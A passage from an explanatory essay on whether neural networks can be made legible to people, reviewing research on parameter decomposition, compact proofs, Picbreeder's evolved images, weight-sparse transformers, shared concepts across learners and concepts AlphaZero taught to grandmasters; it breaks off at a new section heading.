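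Explanations of single predictions can also be too short. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">". Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that were enough to produce this prediction when every other piece was switched off. But the prediction failed completely when an adversarial search chose which of the others to switch back on. For the similar prediction after "< u", a search that guarded against this problem needed 162 pieces.

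Even the full decomposition fails if a search for harmful removals runs long enough. The divergence between the decomposition's predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps, so some of the pieces marked as unimportant matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a search can also exploit harmless noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

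They also used VPD to edit the model by hand. Changing one piece made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited their method.

Goodfire sees these results as evidence that language models' weights are not too complex to understand. An outside test on larger models was less encouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to single matrices from three pretrained models. They showed a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the pieces came from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, the language model chose correctly 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It chose correctly 62% of the time with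 pieces found by Cao and colleagues' own method.

Cao and colleagues argue that a matrix can be split in many ways and that the weights alone don't determine which split reflects the model's mechanisms. So their method ties every piece to a feature in the activations. The comparison may be unfair to VPD, which relies on the output of a whole network and was not designed for single matrices. But nobody has shown that VPD gives readable pieces in a large model.

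### Understanding as a shorter proof

Someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove it is accurate without checking every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure understanding. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison.

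The networks use a simple method. They give much more attention to larger numbers, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that use different amounts of knowledge about this method. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
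|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Attention and copying are separate steps, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Attention also depends mainly on the size of each number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cheaper estimates of the errors in attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The proof in the second row doesn't have to check every list of four numbers, because if a network gets certain simpler lists right, with at most three different numbers each, it must also get the full list right. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points, while even shorter proofs lower it much more.

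The strength of a proof's guarantee also depends on how faithful the explanation is. Some of the short proofs assume that a single pattern determines attention, and they gave better guarantees for networks in which this was closer to the truth, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. Wu and colleagues did this when they compared explanations for networks that combine rearrangements, as described earlier.

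Small errors without any pattern are the main obstacle. In the networks that find the largest number, the main attention pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest causes little error. But attention is the product of four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

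### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proofs unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* suggests assuming that errors are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. Unlike a proof, the resulting estimate can be wrong, but it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did for the networks that find the largest number.

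ARC scores an explanation by its total surprise,

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation,

with both measured in bits. The example is a circuit with eight inputs, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either answer, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. Because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, and the total is about 107.

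The full explanation is that the circuit's two halves always give opposite answers, so the final OR always receives one TRUE. One half has an AND gate wherever the other has an OR, and the NOT gates are arranged to match. Pointing out all these correspondences takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

This measure also applies to networks that memorize facts. A list of the facts is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. An explanation can therefore have the lowest possible total and still be far too long for a person to read.

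### Does shorter mean easier to read?

These methods would work best if the shortest accurate description were also the easiest for people to follow. That is doubtful in general, since the shortest programs look random, and the smallest circuit for adding five bits is harder to explain than the obvious one.

Parameter decomposition ran into the same problem. A rank-one piece is simple in that it takes few numbers to specify, but some pieces seemed to perform two unrelated functions, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty to encourage the method to separate them. They acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

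The gap is even wider with proofs. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is one sentence, but the proof that retains 95% accuracy takes over 30 million operations, more than anyone would read. ARC explicitly wants mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones, and suggests using gradient descent to find them. Such an explanation might capture what is simple about a network and let a computer check the network for dangerous behavior, even if no person could follow the explanation.

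The best reply is that networks and people can use much of the same structure in the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders compress activations well because the features that generate the data are sparse. Handwritten digits consist of strokes, so a short description of many digits will probably use strokes, whether a person or a network produces it. Compression can also remove clutter that has nothing to do with the data, such as the meaningless connection from "IN" to "utions" in the small language model discussed earlier.

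The reply is more convincing for what a network represents than for how it computes. Networks trained on modular addition use the same wrap-around structure as the textbook method, but they compute with sine waves. Shared structure makes it more likely that an explanation exists in terms people could learn, though they might not have thought of that explanation themselves.

To test this, researchers could take several equally accurate decompositions of the same network with different lengths, remove a part, and ask people to predict the effect. If shorter decompositions led to better predictions, description length would be a useful guide to legibility. The odd-one-out tests don't answer this question, because the judge was a language model and it only had to recognize when a piece is active, not what it does. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the shortest description also looked the most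 natural, but that was the researchers' impression.

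## Can search be made to produce legible solutions?

Researchers use decomposition methods to look for a readable description of a finished network. They can also change the search so that it finds a readable solution from the start. Several such changes work in small systems, but the one that has made the most progress with language models takes a great deal of compute.

### Changing goals and costly connections

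An ordinary evolutionary search doesn't reward a circuit for having separate parts. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, rewarded separate parts indirectly, by changing the goal. They evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. One goal was

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

and the other was the same formula with OR in place of AND. The goal switched every 20 generations. Circuits that evolved for one fixed goal were usually tangled, while those that evolved under switching goals tended to have a separate module for each XOR.

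The standard construction uses four NAND gates for each XOR, plus two for the AND or three for the OR. When the goal switches, only the last few gates have to change, so a population with this design recovers quickly. In a tangled circuit, the same switch might require changes throughout. The modular design has this advantage only because the two goals share subproblems; otherwise, no part of the old circuit would be worth keeping.

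In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalized connections. Small neural networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and the task was to detect whether both sides showed certain patterns. They selected some populations for accuracy alone and others for both accuracy and few connections. Q, a common measure of modularity, compares the number of connections inside groups of units with the number expected by chance. It reached 0.42 in the populations with the connection penalty and 0.18 in the others.

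Thompson's tone circuit evolved toward one fixed goal with no penalty for connections, so its lack of separate parts is consistent with both results. But Q measures wiring, not whether a person can follow the mechanism. Both experiments also used tasks that divide neatly into parts, and many real tasks may not divide this way.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user picked one or more of 15 images, and the site showed altered offspring of those picked. Users could publish pictures for others to continue breeding. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its position. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered the network's weights and occasionally added units and connections.

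One of the best-known pictures is a skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to draw it. They first rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps on a 256 × 256-pixel version of the picture. The two networks' skulls look identical.

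The only inputs are positions, so the output of every hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture. The evolved network has 24 distinct patterns, and its other units only pass these along. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has far more distinct patterns. Many are irregular patchworks of fine detail, and the left and right halves don't match until the final layer.

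Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what one part could, such as the two sides of a face, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture disturbs others. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

The difference is clearest when a single weight changes. In the evolved network that draws a skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink, while the rest of the skull stays recognizable. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture, usually breaking its symmetry. Similarly, the evolved apple network has a weight that swings only the stem, while in the trained one a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem. Kumar and colleagues picked the examples that showed each network at its best and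 published the full set. They also found the disorder in trained networks made only of ReLU units.

This tests the mismatch thesis more directly than Thompson's circuit did, because a legible solution with the same output exists for comparison. In the legible solution, someone who knows which weight controls the mouth can predict what changing it will do. Gradient descent could have found that solution, since the layout allowed it, but it found an opaque one.

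Compressing a solution doesn't necessarily make it legible. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest network for drawing the skull might have no separate control for the mouth, because a single picture never requires the mouth to move.

### Did the people supply the order?

Kumar and colleagues accept that it matters that the pictures were chosen by people, who like symmetry. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th generations, and something like a face appeared before anything like a skull. Later features could build on a network that was already symmetric. On this account, the network was readable because of the order in which it acquired its features.

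An earlier experiment suggests that the evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't produce this order. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) gave Picbreeder's own software six pictures from the site as targets. A formula replaced the person choosing and scored each candidate by its similarity to the target. Each run had 150 candidates and up to 30,000 generations.

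| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original | Connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 5 | 23.4 on average |
| Crescent | 11 | 7 | 26.4 on average |
| Eye | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 12 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 0 | 75 | none succeeded |
| Skull | 0 | 57 | none succeeded |

The original skull took 74 generations of 15 pictures each. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a search that rewards similarity to a skull would discard them. According to Woolley and Stanley, such a search bloats the network by adding one small patch after another, each of which makes the picture slightly more like a skull. Some of the extra connections may instead have accumulated because the successful runs typically lasted hundreds or thousands of generations and nothing in the score discouraged growth.

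The comparison is also slightly unfair to the automated search, which had to find one particular picture. Picbreeder's users came across the skull among thousands of other images, and Woolley and Stanley say even a person could hardly breed it again from scratch. They add that users who arrived with a specific goal often found the site frustrating.

Picking three attractive examples could also exaggerate the contrast. In reply, Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that separate, meaningful controls were common in Picbreeder's networks.

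Another objection is that each network draws only one picture. Training on many skulls with open and closed mouths would favor representing the mouth separately. Kumar and colleagues answer that each pixel is a separate example, an input with its own correct output, so the picture is the network's entire behavior. They compare it to everything a language model can do. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because 65,536 pixels of one skull contain no information about how skulls vary. The researchers concede that training on more skulls might unify the representation, and leave that experiment to others. But they expect data to remain scarce at the frontiers of knowledge, where they most want AI to be creative.

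The trained network might also be orderly in a different basis, with each unit mixing several meaningful quantities, as in the rotated two-layer network described earlier. Kumar and colleagues looked for the directions along which each layer's activations vary most, and found only slightly more order. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of basis. The evolved network's pictures stayed symmetric under these changes, while the trained network's became badly distorted.

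This is good evidence that the trained network is fragile in most directions, but it could still have a few meaningful directions that random sampling would almost always miss. The evolved network passes the test easily because any mixture of symmetric patterns is symmetric.

The networks also differ in their wiring. The evolved skull network has 57 connections, while the layered version that Kumar and colleagues trained connects each unit to every unit in the next layer. When they ran gradient descent on the original sparse wiring, all three attempts got stuck. So it is hard to say how much of the disorder comes from gradient descent and how much from the extra connections and the random start.

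Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem, but their evidence is indirect. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but miscounted chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They acknowledge that a better answer doesn't show whether the model developed a unified mechanism or just learned more cases.

### Replacing the people

If the order comes from an open-ended search, it might appear without people guiding the search. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of Picbreeder in which AI agents choose the images. In most experiments the agents were copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can read images. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. The agents had no target picture, but their instructions told them to aim for familiar objects.

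The agents kept returning to the same kinds of image and made smaller leaps than people had. One run with a cheaper Gemini model produced a cruder skull than the original. When Earle and colleagues changed its weights one at a time, the picture changed smoothly and usually still resembled a skull, but no weight controlled only the mouth or an eye. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) describes this skull as less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent but less cleanly separated than the one people bred. This is only one skull, however. Earle and colleagues note that it differed from the others from the start and that NEAT might account for the smoothness. Comparing it with a skull that NEAT evolved towards a fixed target would help, but Woolley and Stanley never got one.

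In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues kept gradient descent and changed the loss. Their "unified factored organizer" is an autoencoder that learns to compress the main network's hidden activations. They trained the main network to do its task and to produce activations the autoencoder can reconstruct. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so the extra loss favors them. A network trained this way drew Picbreeder's butterfly almost as accurately as a network trained the ordinary way, and its hidden patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely.

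The method also sped up grokking in a transformer learning division modulo 97. With weight decay, the fastest version reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about one-twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the reduction was more than 100-fold. These figures count only the transformer's training steps, not the autoencoder's training. They show that the method helps networks generalize sooner, but not that people find the results easier to understand. The evidence of legibility in the butterfly example is how the patterns look.

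### Networks that separate independent factors

Other experiments suggest that ordinary training already produces separate representations when the structure of the data favors them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five parallel hidden processes. Each token combined one symbol from each process, but the transformer received only an arbitrary number from 0 to 431 for each token. To predict the next token well, it had to keep track of all five processes.

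Describing the state of each of the five processes takes two numbers, so tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, whereas a network that tracked the combinations would have needed 135. Larger networks, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. The network also represented the processes along nearly perpendicular directions, so changes in one barely affected the representation of another.

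Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens at random, which made separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. With one token in five replaced, the networks still settled close to the ten-dimensional solution. With more noise, they started near it and added dimensions later in training. This simplicity bias favors a solution that people would also find simple.

Shai and colleagues present the result as an optimistic reply to Kumar and colleagues. It also strengthens the objection that the skull network was trained on only one picture. In Shai and colleagues' sequences, each process appears in many states while the others vary, whereas the skull's mouth never moves. The two results are therefore compatible, and variety in the data may explain much of the difference between them.

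But a factored representation can still be hard to interpret. The directions need not line up with individual neurons, and Shai and colleagues found them because they had built the five processes and knew what to look for. They acknowledge that finding such directions without this knowledge will require new tools. The experiment also examines what the network keeps track of, not how it updates that information.

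### Setting most of the weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the mechanism itself simpler by limiting the number of connections. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

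Limiting the number of weights tends to produce a network that takes a signal from one unit, rather than spreading it over several as weight decay does. A reader then has only one connection to follow.

To measure legibility, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The program replaced every part of the model outside the circuit with that part's average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on its training data.

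OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit that matches closing quotation marks to opening ones, using 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The paper calls this exactly the algorithm one would expect.

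Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and that unmatched brackets in a comment would make it close too many. Both predictions were correct, and dense models of similar ability made such mistakes too. People could therefore use the explanation to predict new behavior.

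Understanding each of the three circuits by hand took one researcher about a day, and these circuits were chosen because they seemed simple. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, is only partly explained. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs.

### Readable but possibly unfaithful circuits

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) raises the concern that a small circuit can do a task without showing how the full model does it. The search rewards circuits that are small and give good answers while the rest of the model is frozen at its average values, so it may find parts that solve the task in a way the full model doesn't. In the full model, those parts receive other signals and may play different roles.

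Gao and colleagues also did the reverse. When they deleted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance dropped sharply. This shows that the parts matter, but not that they do the same job in the full model as in the isolated circuit. The mistakes on long lists are better evidence of that, because the full model made them too. Gao and colleagues agree that replacing parts with averages is an imperfect test, and say that full confidence would require a stricter one.

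Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested one weight at a time across ordinary text, which avoided having to choose a circuit. They set the weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions describing those places. One weight, for example, matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

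To score a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied, then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it in the described places recovers 90% of that, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 10%, the score is

min(0.9, 1 − 0.1) = 0.9.

A weight passed if its score was at least 0.75 and its description applied to no more than half of the text. The test was repeated on ten new samples of text to rule out lucky matches.

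| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

The sparse models did much better than the dense ones, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable description. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The descriptions could refer only to nearby words, so a weight with a more abstract role would fail even if people could explain it. The percentages also depended heavily on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

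The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does, so it doesn't settle Drori's concern. A model can have many weights with clear triggers and still combine them in a way that a pruned circuit misrepresents.

### The price of legibility

In Picbreeder, search produced legible solutions without reducing picture quality. Finding the original skull took about 1,100 candidate pictures, while gradient descent needed 100,000 steps to reproduce it. But Picbreeder users had to give up choosing the result in advance, and most uses of AI require a particular result.

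Weight-sparse models are trained for a chosen goal, and their main drawback is the computing power they need. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. A sparse model can therefore match a dense one, but Gao and colleagues estimate that it then takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The extra computation is needed every time someone uses the model, as well as during training.

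Some of this inefficiency may come from immature methods. Many neurons stop contributing during training, and software for sparse models could improve. However, Gao and colleagues believe that models with zeros scattered among their weights are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Readable neurons may take much less compute to produce than readable circuits, since a more modern architecture was enough to produce readable neurons in Cammarata's image model.

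None of these methods has produced a legible model as large as those companies now use. The Picbreeder networks have dozens of units, and the evidence for the autoencoder method's speed-up comes from arithmetic with 97 numbers. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest Gemma 3 model has roughly a thousand times as many weights.

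One way to reduce the drawbacks of sparse models is to train one alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Gao and colleagues tried this with a four-layer dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to use the other mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

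For the largest models, Gao and colleagues suggest building such a sparse copy only for a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception. Even this assumes that what the large model does in those situations has a reasonably simple description. They acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no such description, in which case extra computing power wouldn't make them legible.

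## Do more capable systems rely on concepts people lack?

The methods that make networks more legible have so far worked only on small systems. People's ability to understand much more capable systems depends partly on whether those systems use concepts that people have or could learn. In 2019 Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, conjectured that as models become more capable, legibility falls after the simplest models, rises until roughly human level, and then falls again.

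### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote up the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, who confirmed the account in a comment on the post. The curve starts with simple models like linear regression, which are easy to understand. If such a model predicts house prices, its coefficient for floor area is the price of an extra square metre. Somewhat more capable models are harder to understand. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only roughly match. Better models can represent the proper concepts, which makes them more legible. Beyond human level, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien.

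Another commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, belonged on this curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. He thought the same was true even of ordinary image classifiers, from which he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He expected the curve's final fall to come from very useful ideas that take more and more effort to learn. On this view, the explanation gets longer for someone who has only today's concepts, but people can still learn new ones.

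Hubinger suspects that the final fall in legibility depends on who is reading. For a person assisted by AI systems, it might level off or even keep rising.

### The first fall and the rise

A small neural network is harder to read than a short linear regression, though it is less clear that limited capacity is the reason. The network that has to pass five features through two neurons supports Olah's explanation, since it mixes the features only because it is too narrow. But when Cammarata cut a layer of an image classifier to ten neurons, the neurons covered broader categories and stayed readable.

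The main evidence for the rise in 2019 was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, considered this evidence weak because, although the neurons seemed to match human concepts, researchers mostly couldn't say how the network built them. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, people's brains contain human concepts, but neuroscientists can't identify them from the wiring.

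Later evidence is mixed. Cammarata now says that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, which fits the rise. But the improvement in his retrained InceptionV1 came from changing the architecture while keeping the model size and training data the same, so greater capacity can't have caused it.

Clearer concepts also don't guarantee a shorter explanation, because larger models use more neurons for each token. Olah accepted this, and thought a faithful translation of a network into readable code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

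### Why different learners might share concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a theoretical reason to expect capable models to arrive at some of the concepts people use. It holds that distant parts of the world affect each other only through a small amount of summary information, and that many kinds of learner will use those summaries as concepts. In Simon's building, the other rooms respond to a room's average temperature and hardly at all to the temperature of one cubicle. Any learner predicting what happens in the next room will therefore find the average temperature useful, however it learns.

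Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have proved theorems along these lines, and the basic argument is short. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin a million times in the morning and a million times in the afternoon. Either set of tosses is enough to work out the bias R, rounded to the nearest tenth, so

R = f(morning tosses) = g(afternoon tosses).

If a learner's model has a hidden quantity M that accounts for everything the two sets have in common, then someone who knows M learns nothing more about the afternoon tosses from the morning tosses. So f and g are independent given M. But they are also equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Anyone who knows M therefore also knows R.

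This argument doesn't depend on how the learner ranks solutions, so shared data can lead two optimizers to shared concepts even if their implicit simplicity measures differ. Both will represent the bias if they learn from the same kind of data, predict it correctly, and have such an M.

However, M can contain R scrambled together with many other things, so a person may not recognize it. The argument also requires data varied enough to tell concepts apart. If water birds always appear in front of water, simplicity bias determines whether a classifier learns the bird or the background. Shared concepts also don't imply a shared mechanism. Networks trained on modular addition learn the same wrap-around structure that people use, but they compute with sine and cosine waves.

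### Do networks agree with each other?

The Platonic representation hypothesis is a similar claim about trained networks. Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024 that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. One reason they give is simplicity bias, which they expect to be stronger in larger models and which would leave fewer solutions for training to find.

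To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the first a set of pictures and the second the matching captions. They listed each item's nearest neighbours in each model's representation and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 means identical lists. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

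In a stronger test in 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell University translated one text model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text in both. This could work only if the two models arranged their texts in similar ways. But in 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that several standard measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the models still placed the same items close together.

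None of these tests compares networks with people. Two networks could converge on a concept that no person has. Most of the networks also have similar architectures and learned from text that people wrote or pictures that people took, so their training data already contained human concepts. A better test is a system that learned without human examples.

### Chess without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, with no reward for playing like a person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) still found that they could predict the values of many human chess concepts from its activations. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. People and AlphaZero learned from different games with the same rules,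 and those rules seem to make some concepts useful to any strong player.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a pattern that looks more like divergence. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers. They describe this as a drift toward alien representations.

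The drop shows that the familiar concepts are harder to read in the deeper layers, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones have replaced them. The last layers produce the move, so they may discard information that no longer affects it. The concepts could also still exist in another form, as the colours of the pieces did in the Othello network.

### Looking for concepts that people don't have

Strong Go programs had changed how people play long before anyone could read their internals. Players studied the programs' moves and win-probability estimates, and revised their views of many corner positions. But Filan wrote in his review that, as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs.

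Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to do this for chess. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that explores possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations and looked for the v that

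minimizes ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected continuations. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of the entries at zero. An all-zero v would satisfy the condition as written, so the difference presumably has to exceed some margin. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

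This produced many candidates, including familiar concepts and ones that applied to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

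They also tested whether each concept was new to people by trying to rebuild v from patterns in grandmasters' games and from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters left less than 2% of the candidates.

We can't infer from the results how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because concepts were tested on people only if another network could learn them from a few examples.

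### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

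| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But if the standard error measures the variation between concepts, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average can't produce one below about 0.32. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

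Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves. They think this second effect is weaker in players of this level, who look for non-obvious ideas all the time.

When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they found that positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games worked less well than examples of a concept. They didn't repeat this comparison with the grandmasters, who might have improved just as much after seeing any 12 of AlphaZero's plans. In that case, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style but not the particular concepts.

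### Finding the move and explaining it

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Later it gave up its queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn move exposed Black's king. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

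Any good player can follow this explanation. It is harder to say what the puzzle has in common with the others that belong to the same concept. In another example, White's queen makes a quiet move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the common idea is to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the position of a piece. They admit that this may not capture the whole concept, and that it isn't immediately clear exactly what the examples share.

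The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but legibility also requires an explanation that people can state, and nobody produced one that would let another player improve in the same way. Some of their comments do suggest explicit understanding. The player who studied these two puzzles could give several reasons for the queen move, but also called part of the plan "not natural". That player found none of the concept's four moves before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

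AlphaZero's concepts may be less alien to people than they seem. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combine ideas chess players already know, but apply them in positions where doing so goes against human principles. They suspect that people learn habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero develops its own habits and puts less weight on the value of the pieces. This fits Olah's expectation that people can learn such concepts with effort.

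The study also provides little evidence about how AlphaZero computes its plans. Schut and colleagues used the network's activations to group the puzzles, but the grandmasters saw only positions and moves. From these they learned something about which plans AlphaZero tends to choose.

### Physics without puzzles

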